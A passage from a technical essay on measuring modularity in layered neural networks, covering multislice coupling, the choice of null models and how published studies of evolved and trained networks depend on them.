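The formula subtracts no expected value from the couplings. A coupling joins a node to itself across slices by definition, so a random network with the same slices would contain it too, and subtracting its expected value would cancel it exactly. Mucha and colleagues avoid this cancellation by deriving the score from a random walker and weighting steps between slices separately from steps within them. The user chooses the size of the reward by setting $\omega$, so the reward is not evidence of structure beyond chance.

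### One slice for each weight matrix

The formula applies directly to a layered network if each weight layer is a slice. Each hidden neuron then has two coupled copies, a receiver in one slice and a sender in the next. Inputs and outputs have one copy each. Ecologists have studied networks of the same form. In a synthetic example in *The Multilayer Nature of Ecological Networks*, plants correspond to hidden neurons, since one slice links them to the parasites on their roots and another links them to the animals that eat them.

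Each slice is bipartite, so it needs Barber's null, but the main formula of Mucha and colleagues applies the standard null to each slice separately. Even this is safer than applying the standard null to the whole network, because the expected number of connections between distant layers is then zero. In the uniform stack with three weight layers, splitting the network in the middle scores −1/6 within the slices, compared with +1/6 when one standard null covers the whole network, so the false blocks of layers no longer appear.

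The standard null still penalises grouping neurons in the same layer, as it did in the unbalanced example with 30 neurons. Mucha and colleagues also derive Barber's null from the random walker. If each step must end on the other kind of node, the chance of reaching any particular node of that kind doubles, so the divisor changes from $2m$ to $m$.

With Barber's null, the score for a layered network simplifies to

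$$Q(\omega) = \frac{\sum_\ell m_\ell Q_\ell + \omega S}{m + \omega H}$$

where $H$ is the number of hidden neurons and $S$ is the number whose two copies share a module. As before, $Q_\ell$ is the Barber score of weight layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is its total weight. *Community detection in temporal multilayer networks, with an application to correlation networks* (2015) makes the same split for time slices with any null. It calls the number of nodes that keep their module from one slice to the next the partition's persistence, and describes the search as a trade-off between persistence and structure within the slices.

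### From separate layers to one partition

At $\omega = 0$ the slices are uncoupled, so the search finds the best partition of each weight layer separately. Module labels in different slices are then unrelated, so whether a neuron has changed module is undefined. With any positive $\omega$, the search matches labels across slices so that as many neurons as possible keep their module.

When $\omega$ is large enough, every hidden neuron keeps its module in the best partition. All partitions with this property have $S = H$, so the coupling adds the same amount to each, and the best one is the one with the highest layer-wise score.

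A finite $\omega$ is enough to keep both copies of each hidden neuron in the same module in the best partition. Suppose a neuron's two copies are in different modules. Moving the copy on the side where the neuron has less strength into the other copy's module lowers the within-slice sum by less than twice that strength and adds $\omega$. So it is enough for $\omega$ to be at least twice the smaller of the incoming and outgoing strengths of every hidden neuron.

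The two limits also give a measure of alignment that doesn't depend on $\omega$:

$$G = \sum_\ell \frac{m_\ell}{m}\max Q_\ell \;-\; \max \sum_\ell \frac{m_\ell}{m}\,Q_\ell$$

The first part uses the best partition for each weight layer separately, while the second requires a single partition for the whole network. $G$ is never negative, and it is zero if the best partitions of adjacent weight layers group the hidden neurons they share in the same way.

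The earlier network with inputs $A$ and $B$ and outputs $X$ and $Y$ is crossed, because $A$ connects to $h_1$ and $h_2$ but $X$ receives from $h_1$ and $h_3$. In a matching version, $X$ receives from $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $Y$ receives from the other two hidden units. All weights are 1 in both networks.

Each weight layer alone has a best score of 0.5 in both versions. The best joint score is also 0.5 in the matching version, so $G = 0$, but it is 0.3125 in the crossed version, so $G = 0.1875$. The table shows the best partition at several values of $\omega$. In the matching version, the best partition always has a within-slice score of 0.5.

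| $\omega$ | Matching: neurons that keep their module | Matching: $Q(\omega)$ | Crossed: within-slice score | Crossed: neurons that keep their module | Crossed: $Q(\omega)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 4 of 4 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 4 of 4 | 0.89 |

In the crossed version, the change happens at $\omega = 0.75$. Forcing the last two neurons to keep their module lowers the within-slice sum from 4 to 2.5 but adds $2\omega$, so it increases the total only when $\omega$ is above 0.75.

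Below the threshold, the number of neurons that change module is meaningful, but which two change depends on how the modules are paired. Pairing $A$'s module with $X$'s makes $h_2$ and $h_3$ change, while pairing it with $Y$'s makes $h_1$ and $h_4$ change. Both pairings have the same score, so the choice between them is arbitrary and gives no reason to single out either pair of neurons as links between groups.

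The plant example behaves similarly. Without coupling, each slice has three modules and the score is 0.667, the score for three equal, completely separate modules. When the couplings are similar in weight to the connections, about half of the plants belong to different modules in the two slices. At $\omega = 1000$, which approximates infinite coupling, every plant belongs to the same module in both slices.

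### Testing whether the alignment is real

A random network can also have a positive $G$, because random weight matrices have partitions with positive scores and there is no reason to expect the partitions of different matrices to match. Testing whether a network has modules that don't line up therefore requires comparing its $G$ with that of randomised copies.

*Dynamic reconfiguration of human brain networks during learning* (Bassett, Wymbs and colleagues, 2010) introduced three kinds of randomised copy for multislice networks. The slices were successive time windows of brain activity in people learning to press sequences of buttons.

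- The connectional null rewires the connections within each slice but keeps each node's number of connections.
- The nodal null joins each node to a randomly chosen node in the next slice instead of to its own copy.
- The temporal null puts the slices in random order.

These networks serve only for comparison and play no part in the score itself.

The nodal null is the best null model for testing whether modules align across layers. In a layered network, it shuffles which outgoing weights belong to which hidden neuron. Each weight matrix keeps its wiring and therefore its best separate score, so only the joint score can change. If the real network's joint score is higher than those of nearly all the shuffled networks, its modules line up better than expected by chance.

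The matching network above is too small for this test because a third of the 24 possible orders of its hidden neurons preserve the match. With 20 hidden neurons in two groups of ten, only about one order in 92,000 preserves it.

The other two nulls transfer less easily. In an unpruned weight matrix, every permitted connection already exists, so rewiring cannot change anything. Bassett, Porter and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Detection of Dynamic Community Structure in Networks*, faced a similar problem with slices in which each node could connect only to its neighbours in a chain. They kept the connections in place and shuffled their weights. They also replaced the standard null in the score with one in which the expected weight is the average for every existing connection and zero elsewhere.

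The temporal null is harder to justify for a neural network. Weight matrices of different shapes cannot simply be swapped, and even when the shapes match, neuron 5 in one layer does not correspond to neuron 5 in another.

*The Multilayer Nature of Ecological Networks* applies all three tests to bipartite slices. Its data record which of 56 parasite species infected which of 22 small mammal species in Siberia during six summers. Each summer is a slice, and the couplings are the relative changes in each species' abundance from one summer to the next.

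| Network | Score | Number of modules |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.55 | 6.3 |
| Connections shuffled within slices | 0.41 | 4.9 |
| Host identities shuffled between slices | 0.21 | 38.6 |
| Parasite identities shuffled between slices | 0.21 | 94.6 |
| Order of summers shuffled | 0.55 | 17.1 |

Shuffling identities had the largest effect on $Q$, although it leaves the pattern of infection within each summer unchanged. The modules in this network therefore depend heavily on species keeping similar partners over time. Shuffling the order of the summers did not change $Q$ but nearly tripled the number of modules, so a test based only on $Q$ would have missed the difference.

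### Choosing the coupling

The main drawback of the method is that the user has to choose $\omega$. In 2012, Bassett, Porter and colleagues wrote that no one had yet discussed a systematic way to do so in the literature. In their 2017 review, *Multilayer Brain Networks*, Vaiana and Muldoon cite some progress towards principled choices but still call the parameter "not well understood".

The choice of coupling strength can reverse a conclusion. In the learning study, Bassett and colleagues measured how much each module's membership overlapped from one time window to the next. The overlap was greater in the real brain networks than in the randomised ones when coupling was weak, but smaller when coupling was strong.

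They used $\omega = 1$ for their main results because their connection weights ranged from 0 to 1. In a wide neural network, a neuron's total strength is a better guide to the coupling than the weight of a single connection, because a hidden neuron may have hundreds of connections but only one coupling to its other copy. If we replace every neuron in the crossed example with 100 identical neurons and keep all weights at 1, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 75, so at $\omega = 1$ the slices would still have their separate best partitions.

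The effect of $\omega$ also depends on the size of the weights. Doubling every weight doubles the threshold. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make the same $\omega$ strong in one layer and weak in another, unless every weight matrix is first scaled to have the same total weight.

Scores at different values of $\omega$ are not comparable, because the couplings count in both the numerator and the denominator. A fully connected stack with four layers of ten neurons and equal weights has no modules. With all its neurons in one module, it scores 0 at $\omega = 0$, 0.5 at $\omega = 15$ and 0.99 at $\omega = 1000$. The infection network's score of 0.99 at $\omega = 1000$ is equally uninformative. Reporting the within-slice score and the share of neurons that keep their module separately avoids this problem.

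Researchers can try a range of $\omega$ values instead of defending one. *Community detection in temporal multilayer networks, with an application to correlation networks* does this with an example of ten slices and two groups of four nodes. One node switches groups in two of the slices, linking to two members of its new group in one slice and to all four in the other. As $\omega$ increases, the best partition among those compared stops showing the weaker switch at about 0.8 and the stronger one at about 1.8. The value of $\omega$ at which a switch disappears therefore measures how strongly the connections support it.

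Comparison with the nodal null can narrow the range. Bassett, Porter and colleagues found that the scores of their brain and finger-movement networks exceeded those of the nodal null most clearly when $\omega$ and the resolution parameter were both near 1. However, repeated searches agreed less at that setting than elsewhere, so a large difference in score did not mean that the modules were reliable.

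Trying a range of $\omega$ values also provides a check on the search. Mucha and colleagues proved that if one partition is the best at two values of $\omega$, it is also the best at every value between them. If a search finds the same partition at 0.2 and 0.6 but a different one that scores higher at 0.4, it must have missed a better partition at 0.2 or 0.6.

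## Which features the null should hold fixed

Besides confining connections to adjacent layers, the layer-wise null preserves each neuron's incoming and outgoing strength. A researcher could choose to preserve less than that, or more. The review *null models in network neuroscience* describes a spectrum from liberal nulls, which control few network properties, to conservative ones, which reproduce many. Any structure the null reproduces no longer counts as modularity, because the score includes only the weight beyond what the null predicts.

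### From loose to strict

A single weight layer has $p$ senders, $q$ receivers, $M$ connections and total weight $m$. Sender $i$ has degree $g_i$ and strength $k_i$, and receiver $j$ has degree $h_j$ and strength $d_j$. The average connection weight is $\bar w = m/M$.

| What the null keeps | Expected weight from $i$ to $j$ | What no longer counts as modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections and total weight | $m/(pq)$ | The layer's density and overall size of weights |
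| The layer's weights, shuffled | $m/(pq)$ | Also a few weights being much larger than the rest |
| Each neuron's degree | $\bar w\, g_i h_j/M$ | Some neurons having more connections |
| Each neuron's strength | $k_i d_j/m$ | Some neurons carrying more weight |
| The pruning pattern, with the surviving weights shuffled | $\bar w$ if the connection survived, otherwise 0 | Which connections survived |

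The first two nulls have the same expected weights, so they give every partition the same $Q$. They differ only when used to generate random networks for a later comparison. A layer shuffle keeps any very large weights, and these can make a group look cohesive by chance.

In an unpruned layer every sender connects to every receiver, so the degree null and the pattern null also reduce to $m/(pq)$. The null used in the score can then spread the weight either evenly or in proportion to strength.

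These nulls are not strictly nested, because the strength null ignores the pruning pattern and the pattern null keeps degrees but not strengths. Cimini, Squartini and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Statistical Physics of Real-World Networks* that if strengths are the only constraint, the most random network spreads each node's strength over nearly all its possible partners, so it is almost fully connected however sparse the real one is. For a pruned neural network, such samples would undo the pruning. *Scale invariance and statistical significance in complex weighted networks* (2025) raises the same problem and discusses nulls that constrain degrees and strengths together.

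*A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* (Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical way to sample networks that keep strengths. Simulated annealing rearranges the weights at random and increasingly favours changes that bring each node's strength closer to its real value. In a neural network, we could rearrange only the weights on one layer's surviving connections, which would keep the connection pattern exactly and the strengths approximately. Milisav and colleagues note that nulls that keep only the number of connections per node are still the most widely used, even for weighted networks.

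Randomisation procedures can preserve less than they appear to, so it is worth checking what each one keeps. One null in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a study of the wiring of a fly larva's brain, swaps the endpoints of connections but leaves each weight with its sender, which preserves every neuron's outgoing strength but not its incoming strength. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) tested a popular shortcut for preserving strengths in human brain networks, which gives the largest weights to connections between the strongest regions. The shortcut reproduced the strengths less accurately (0.88) than annealing did (above 0.99).

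### Three verdicts that depend on the null

The first example is a weight layer with four senders and four receivers. Two neurons on each side are strong and two are weak. The weight from sender $i$ to receiver $j$ is $a_i b_j$, with $a = b = (3, 3, 1, 1)$, so the weight is 9 between two strong neurons, 3 between a strong and a weak neuron, and 1 between two weak neurons. The weights sum to 64.

If the strong neurons form one module and the weak neurons another, the modules contain 40/64 of the weight, or 0.625, and half of the 16 pairs. A null that spreads the weight evenly therefore gives this partition a score of 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125. A search under this null would reach 0.31 by grouping the strong neurons and putting each weak neuron in its own module. Under the strength-keeping null, the expected weight of every pair equals its actual weight, $a_i b_j$, so every partition scores 0.

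The strength-keeping null gives the better answer if modules are supposed to show which senders prefer which receivers. Strong and weak senders alike send three quarters of their weight to the strong receivers, so they all have the same preference. If both layers are hidden layers in a ReLU network, the difference between strong and weak neurons can be an arbitrary result of scaling. We can divide each sender's outgoing weights by $a_i$ and multiply its incoming weights by $a_i$, then make the matching change for each receiver. The network still computes the same function, but all 16 weights are now 1 and the even null also gives 0. Inputs and outputs can't be rescaled this way, so their strengths may be meaningful.

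The strength-keeping null looks worse in the second example. The network has two weight layers of equal total weight and consists of two disconnected subnetworks, each with half the neurons of every layer. One subnetwork carries 90% of the weight in the first weight layer and 10% in the second, and the other carries the rest.

Over the whole network, each subnetwork has half of the weight, so the standard score is $1 - 1/2 = 0.50$. The layer-wise null treats each weight layer separately. In both layers, the expected fraction of weight inside the subnetworks is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so the score is only 0.18, although no connection runs between the subnetworks. This is the highest score possible with these strengths, because all the weight is already inside the subnetworks. A low score can therefore mean that the modules are very unequal rather than weakly separated, and reporting the highest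 possible score next to the actual one helps to distinguish the two.

Rescaling explains this case as well. If we divide the weights entering the first subnetwork's hidden neurons by 3, multiply the weights leaving them by 3, and do the reverse in the second subnetwork, each subnetwork has half of the total weight in each layer. The network still computes the same function, but its layer-wise score rises to 0.50. Normalising the hidden neurons before scoring would have avoided the problem.

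The third example has a bottleneck. Its five neuron layers have 100, 100, 5, 100 and 100 neurons, and all connections have weight 1. Everything that reaches the last two layers passes through the five neurons in the middle layer. Dividing the network just after that layer cuts 500 of its 21,000 connections and gives a standard score of 0.48. The layer-wise score is 0, as it is for every partition into whole layers.

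| Example | Even spread within each weight layer | Strengths kept within each weight layer | Standard null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak neurons | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate subnetworks, 90/10 and 10/90 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Early and late halves around a bottleneck | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

If the designer chose a layer of five neurons, a score of 0 is reasonable, because training did not create the bottleneck. But if all five layers began with 100 neurons and pruning removed 95 from the middle one, training would have divided the network into an early and a late stage. The layer-wise null would still give a score of 0, because it holds each weight layer's total fixed.

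A looser null could detect this bottleneck without raising the scores of deeper networks. It would spread the network's total weight evenly over all the pairs that the original architecture could connect. Of those 40,000 pairs, 30,000 lie inside the two halves, so the expected share of the weight there is 0.75. The actual share is 0.98, so the score is 0.23. Before pruning, the actual share was also 0.75 and the score was 0. This null works best on unweighted graphs, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network changes that layer's share of the total weight.

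### The case for strict nulls

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* argues that a null should include all the important facts already known about a system. If it omits one, any measure that depends on that fact will look significant, and the researcher will rediscover the fact under a new name. The article calls such a test circular because its result is almost certain in advance.

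One of its examples is a toy brain network with a "controllable core", a group of regions that need little stimulation to become active. The network scores 3.02 on a measure of this core. Random networks that keep only each region's number of connections have a significantly lower median of 2.72 ($p < 0.01$). Random networks that also keep the known modules have a median of 3.00, which is not significantly different from the network's score ($p = 0.36$), so the core was a by-product of modules and well-connected regions.

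The article estimates that 56% of the network neuroscience studies it evaluated contained at least one circular analysis, and roughly extrapolates that the problem affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. It does not assess how much the problem changed each study's conclusions.

The argument also applies to the layers of a neural network. The architecture already rules out connections from the first layer to the tenth, so a higher modularity score than a null model that allows such connections is no evidence about training.

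Deciding what else counts as a known fact is harder. The null for the toy brain network includes modules because neuroscientists regard them as established and want to test something else. A researcher testing whether a neural network has modules can't include them in the null. The principle therefore favours strict nulls only for features that the researcher isn't testing.

### The case against strict nulls

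A null that kept every weight in its place would match the network exactly, so every partition would score 0. A strict null that fixes less than this can still reproduce the structure a researcher hopes to explain, and that structure then doesn't count toward the score.

Fixing the pruning pattern shows most clearly how a null can hide modularity. Suppose training and pruning leave two separate subnetworks of equal size, each fully connected from layer to layer with equal weights. This is the most modular outcome that pruning could produce, and the division into these two subnetworks scores 0.50 under each of the first four nulls in the opening table. It scores 0 under the pattern null, because that null predicts every surviving weight exactly.

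The pattern null is still useful for a narrower question, whether the surviving weights have a modular arrangement beyond the pattern. Researchers can answer both questions by comparing the real network with two sets of random copies. One set shuffles all the weights in each layer, zeros included, and the other shuffles only the surviving weights. Filan and colleagues used both kinds of copy. If $S$ is the real network's score on some measure, and $\bar S_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar S_{\text{pattern}}$ are the average scores of the two sets, then

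$$S - \bar S_{\text{all}} = \left(\bar S_{\text{pattern}} - \bar S_{\text{all}}\right) + \left(S - \bar S_{\text{pattern}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the pattern, and the second is the effect of where the weights sit within it.

Bertamini and colleagues introduced this decomposition, divided by the standard deviation of the random copies, to study brain networks as reservoirs, which are recurrent networks with fixed connections where only the final readout is trained. Earlier work had found that human brain wiring performs better than rewired versions of itself, but rewiring also moves the weights. Across 200 adult brain networks, the placement of weights accounted for 28%, 56% or 75% of the advantage, depending on which of three nulls they used. The wiring had a smaller but consistent effect. The middle term needs many samples. A single shuffle added noise of about one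 standard deviation, enough to reverse the sign of the wiring effect in some people, so they averaged at least 25 shuffles.

For neural networks, a sensible criterion is whether a feature existed before training. The arrangement of layers and their original widths did, so any null should hold them fixed. The pruning pattern, the strengths and the total weight of each layer result at least partly from training, so holding them fixed needs a reason. In ReLU networks, there is a good reason to fix strengths, because a hidden neuron's strength depends on an arbitrary scale. No such reason applies to the pruning pattern once pruning is complete, so a null that fixes the pattern should supplement a looser null instead of replacing it.

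### Wiring distance in brain networks

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about whether the null should account for distance. Long nerve fibres take more material and energy than short ones, which the standard null ignores. In *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework for brain network exploratory analysis*, Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues (2021) call that null "almost a straw man" as a comparison for real brain data. Betzel shares this objection.

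The problem appears clearly in artificial networks. In *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks*, Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues (2017) built six networks of the same density. Three had two, four and eight modules. The other three had none: a random network, a lattice, and a network in which the chance of a connection depended only on distance. The network with eight modules had the highest $Q$, but the lattice and the distance-based network both scored higher than the networks with two and four modules. Layered networks get an inflated $Q$ in much the same way.

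Their remedy was to replace the standard null inside $Q$ with one based on distance:

$$P_{ij} = \min\left(1,\ \alpha e^{-\beta D_{ij}}\right)$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance between regions $i$ and $j$. They chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that the null had as many expected connections as the real network and made that network as probable as possible.

They then applied both nulls to a network of 1,014 brain regions, averaged over 30 adults. The standard null gave four modules and the distance null gave 82, many of which spanned both hemispheres. The distance null's modules were also more spread out in space than the standard null's modules of the same size. Under the distance null, regions that control movement and process touch had links spread over more modules, while visual regions and the default mode network (active when a person is at rest) looked more self-contained.

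Part of the difference between 4 and 82 modules comes from the resolution parameter. For each null, Betzel and colleagues chose the value at which repeated searches agreed best, which was 1 for the standard null and 2.6 for the distance null. At 2.1, the standard null gave 18 modules.

The 82 modules also show a drawback of a strict null. Eleven contained a single region, most of the rest were small, and only 31 passed a significance test. Betzel and colleagues explain that many regions have few or no long connections, so the null predicts all their connections and grouping them does not raise the score. Whether this is a loss depends on why the connections are short. If two regions lie close together because they need to exchange signals, a null that holds distance fixed removes part of the functional organisation along with the effect of wiring constraints.

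Betzel and colleagues also found that the brain's most highly connected regions tended to share modules under the distance null, more so than under the standard null. They attribute this to the long connections among these regions, but it may partly be because the distance null does not keep degrees. In the example with strong and weak neurons, a null with the same omission grouped the strong neurons together for that reason alone. Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues describe an alternative that swaps only connections of similar length, which keeps the degrees exactly and the total wiring length approximately. They add that keeping strengths as well is much harder.

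In an earlier study, *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014) used distance differently. They kept the standard null in the modularity score $Q$ and compared the maximised $Q$ of a cortical network with that of several kinds of random network.

| Network | $Q$ | Share of real connections retained |
|---|---|---|
| Real cortex | 0.56 | 100% |
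| Random, keeping degrees and each region's total wiring length | 0.48 | 49% |
| Random, keeping degrees only | 0.09 | 5% |

Holding wiring length fixed accounts for about five sixths of the gap in modularity between the real network and the least constrained random networks. Samu and colleagues conclude that wiring constraints explain much, but not all, of the cortex's modularity.

This conclusion is less certain because the length-keeping networks retain almost half of the real connections (last column), so some of their modularity may come from the real modules. More shuffling would probably not have reduced this overlap, since the procedure already made enough swaps to rewire each connection 20 times on average. The random networks were also about as similar to one another as to the real one. Few ways of wiring these regions keep the connections this short, so the study cannot fully separate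 the effects of short wiring from structure that the null could not change.

In other species, too, distance seems to account for much but not all of the modular structure. In *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, model networks with minimal wiring cost had modules that partly matched those of real brains. On a scale where 1 means identical partitions, the agreement was 0.68 for the mouse and 0.62 for the fly. The study's benchmark models reached 0.84 for both.

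The comparison with brains supports a null that keeps the layer structure fixed, but it doesn't support every strict null. A brain can form a long connection, though doing so takes more resources, and evolution may have positioned regions according to how they connect. Holding distance fixed in a brain therefore risks removing learned structure. Holding the layer structure fixed doesn't carry this risk, because a layered network cannot form a connection that skips a layer, and training cannot change that.

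### Inside the score or afterwards

Samu and colleagues used wiring length only to judge a modularity score, while Betzel and colleagues used it to find the modules. Betzel and colleagues argue that comparisons like Samu's could only confirm that real and random brain networks have similar modules, whereas building a distance-based null model into the score revealed modules that the standard search had missed.

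In a layered network, the same difference can lead to a false negative. The earlier network has 15 weight layers and two subnetworks that exchange 20% of their weight. If a search with the standard null returns the four blocks of whole layers, the score is $Q = 0.55$. Random copies that keep each layer's total weight all contain the same four blocks with the same score, so the real network looks ordinary by comparison.

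That comparison corrects the score but leaves the partition unchanged. A researcher might conclude that the network has no modules beyond its layering, even though a search that used the layer-wise null in the score itself could have favored the two subnetworks.

Random copies are still necessary after such a search, because the best partition of a random weight layer usually has a positive score too. The copies should keep the same features as the null inside the score, or the comparison can be misleading. With the even null inside the score, the best partition of the layer with strong and weak neurons scores 0.31, and no shuffled copy can score higher, although more than a third of them equal it. With the strength-keeping null, the best partition scores 0, and no shuffled copy can score lower. The layer moves from the top of the shuffled copies' range to the bottom because shuffling the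 weights changes the strengths. Copies that kept the strengths would not produce this artificially low result.

The fly larva study uses a series of random networks to find the source of a property. One of these nulls keeps the pattern of connections between cell classes and randomises the rest. If this null reproduces the property, the study attributes it to the cell classes, and if not, to finer details of the wiring. In a neural network, layers could take the place of cell classes. A researcher could then report which features are enough to produce the observed score, rather than only how the score compares with a single null.

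### When little is left to randomise

A fully connected layer with equal weights is the limiting case. Rewiring cannot move any of its connections and shuffling its weights changes nothing, so every random copy is identical to the original. The usual z-score (the difference between the original's modularity and the copies' mean, divided by the copies' standard deviation) is then 0/0, which is undefined.

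Lightly pruned dense layers come close to this case, and the usual formula can hide the problem. Suppose four senders and four receivers have 12 unweighted connections. The first two senders connect to all four receivers, and the other two connect only to the first two receivers. The first sender and the first receiver both have degree 4, so the formula $k_i d_j/m$ gives an expected $4 \times 4/12 \approx 1.33$ connections between them, although there can be at most one.

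Because the formula allows repeated connections, Cimini and colleagues consider it accurate only for large, sparse networks. They recommend a maximum-entropy null, which is as random as possible while keeping the average degree of each node at its real value. For a bipartite network, the probability of a connection takes the form

$$p_{ij} = \frac{x_i y_j}{1 + x_i y_j}$$

which cannot exceed 1. A computer finds the positive numbers $x_i$ and $y_j$ that give the right degrees.

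In the small example, whether we find modules depends on which of the two formulas we use. If we group the first two senders with the last two receivers, and the last two senders with the first two receivers, the modules contain 8 of the 12 connections. The number expected under $k_i d_j/m$ is 5.33, so the score is 0.22. But only one network without repeated connections has these degrees. The two receivers of degree 4 must connect to every sender, which uses up all the connections of the last two senders, and the first two senders must connect to every receiver. The maximum-entropy null, taken to its limit here, therefore predicts the real network exactly and gives a score of 0.

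Real-valued weights have no upper limit of 1, so this error affects only unweighted graphs. But any strict null can leave few alternative arrangements, which is easy to check by counting how many connections or weights have moved in the random copies. The fly larva study reports that its class-preserving null moved about 84% of the connections and that fewer than 1 in 10,000 were unable to move, so its constraints still left many possible arrangements.

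## What studies of neural networks found under different nulls

Much of the research on modules in neural networks uses scores designed for networks without layers. Some of the results depend on that choice, but others are supported by evidence that would not change under a different null.

### Networks evolved to recognize patterns

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, used simulated mutation and selection to evolve small networks. The networks saw an eight-pixel "retina" and had to detect patterns in its left and right halves. With a fixed goal, the evolved networks had no clear modules. When the goal kept alternating between "a pattern on both sides" and "a pattern on either side", the networks evolved a separate module for each half. Kashtan and Alon rescaled $Q$ as

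$$Q_m = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

where $Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average score of random networks and $Q_{\max}$ is the highest attainable score. This rescaling removes the effect of layering only if the random networks have the same layers as the real one. For example, if the random networks ignored the layers of a wide four-layer stack, their scores would be close to 0, and almost all of the stack's false score of 1/6 would remain in the numerator.

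A 2022 attempt to replicate the neural network experiment produced no clear modules with either fixed or alternating goals, even with different mutation rates and population sizes. It was not an exact replication, because it used a simpler method of choosing parents than the original. The choice of null is unlikely to explain the failure, because the original modules were visible in the wiring.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used the same retina task and did find that alternating goals increased modularity. Their main experiment kept the goal fixed and compared selection for correct answers alone with selection for both correct answers and a low connection cost, measured as the total squared length of the connections. The networks were strictly layered, with eight inputs, hidden layers of up to eight, four and two neurons, and one output. After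 25,000 generations, the median $Q$ across 50 trials was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it.

Clune and colleagues cite Newman's method and Leicht and Newman's directed version for their modularity score, so they appear to have used the directed standard null. Suppose their architecture has every permitted connection and all weights are equal. The network then has 64 + 32 + 8 + 2 = 106 connections. If the inputs and first hidden layer form one module and the remaining layers form another, 74 connections lie inside modules. The expected number under the null is about 61.9, so $Q = 0.114$. Moving three of the eight neurons in the first hidden layer to the second module raises the score to 0.157. Under the layer-wise null, every partition of this network scores 0.

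We can't subtract 0.157 from the reported scores, even though it is close to the median of 0.18 for networks evolved without a cost. The evolved networks were not fully connected, and the inflation depends on both the wiring and the partition. Consider an idealized solution with 24 connections. On each side of the retina, four inputs each connect to the same two neurons in the first hidden layer. Both of these connect to one neuron in the second hidden layer, which connects to one in the third, and the two sides meet at the output.

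| Partition of the idealized network | Directed standard null | Layer-wise null |
|---|---|---|
| Left side (with the output) and right side | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| Inputs and first hidden layer, and all later layers | 0.222 | 0 |
| Left inputs and their first hidden neurons, the same on the right, and all later layers | 0.500 | 0.333 |

The left-right division has the same score under both nulls, so subtracting 0.114 or 0.157 from it would be wrong. The three-module partition has the highest standard score of the three partitions, but a third of that score comes from layering.

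Part of the difference between 0.42 and 0.18 probably comes from sparsity. Networks evolved with a connection cost had fewer neurons and connections, and sparse networks tend to have higher-scoring partitions even when their wiring is random. Clune and colleagues found that, among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs also tended to have higher $Q$, regardless of performance. Adding a connection cost also raised $Q$ on a task with no separate parts, in which networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on. Comparing each network with random copies that keep its layers and each neuron's number of connections would show how much of the difference remains.

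Their other evidence depends less on the level of $Q$. They divided each network into the two modules with the highest score and checked whether the left and right inputs fell in different modules. This happened in 56% of trials with a connection cost and in none without it. The null still affects this test because it influences which division scores highest. But its bias towards blocks of layers tends to keep all the inputs together, so the test should miss left-right modules more often than it reports false ones. With a layer-wise null, more networks might therefore pass the test in either condition.

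Sparse wiring alone would rarely separate the inputs correctly. If a network had two halves with four inputs each, assigning the inputs at random would separate left from right only once in 35 times. The assignment would not change $Q$. The physical arrangement of the inputs is a more plausible explanation, because left inputs sit near one another and the connection cost penalizes long connections. When Clune and colleagues randomized the input positions, the median $Q$ was still 0.35, so a high score did not require this arrangement.

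They also looked for pairs of neurons whose outputs solved the left and right subproblems perfectly, and found them in 39% of trials with a connection cost and in none without one. This test doesn't use $Q$ or a null, so it is stronger evidence that the networks had divided the task.

In *Modularity and sparsity*, Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2016) tested the link between sparsity and modularity in ten swimming robots that had to find light. Each robot's controller had two inputs, six hidden neurons and two outputs. The hidden neurons had connections among themselves, so the network was not layered. They measured $Q$ with the Louvain method, which normally uses the undirected standard null. Over ten generations the robots' average fitness doubled, but neither modularity nor sparsity followed the same trend. Within generations, selection acted on the sparsity of connections to the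 motors and affected $Q$ only because $Q$ was correlated with sparsity.

Livingston and colleagues interpret $Q = 0$ as meaning that a network has every possible connection. A fully connected version of their controller does have a maximum score of 0, but this interpretation would fail for the fully connected four-layer stack.

### Normalized cut and shuffled weights

Filan and colleagues used the normalized cut, or n-cut, instead of $Q$. For each cluster, n-cut divides the weight leaving the cluster by the cluster's total strength, and then adds up the results:

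$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{c=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_c,\bar X_c)}{K_c}$$

Here $W(X_c,\bar X_c)$ is the weight between cluster $X_c$ and the rest of the network, $K_c$ is the cluster's total strength, and $k$ is the number of clusters. A low n-cut means little weight crosses between clusters.

The formula doesn't mention a null, but it is closely related to the undirected standard null. If all clusters have the same total strength, each has $K_c = 2m/k$. The n-cut is then $k$ times the share of weight between clusters, while $Q$ is the share inside them minus $1/k$. Combining the two gives

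$$\text{n-cut} = k - 1 - kQ$$

For such partitions, a lower n-cut is the same as a higher standard score, so n-cut has the same bias towards blocks of layers. In the uniform stack with four neuron layers, splitting every layer in half lengthwise gives an n-cut of 1, while splitting the stack between its second and third layers gives 2/3, although neither division reflects real modules.

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each to classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In some experiments they then pruned 90% of the weights. To find partitions with a low n-cut, they used spectral clustering, which uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. They called a network absolutely clusterable if its n-cut was low, and relatively clusterable if its n-cut was lower than those of copies with shuffled weight matrices.

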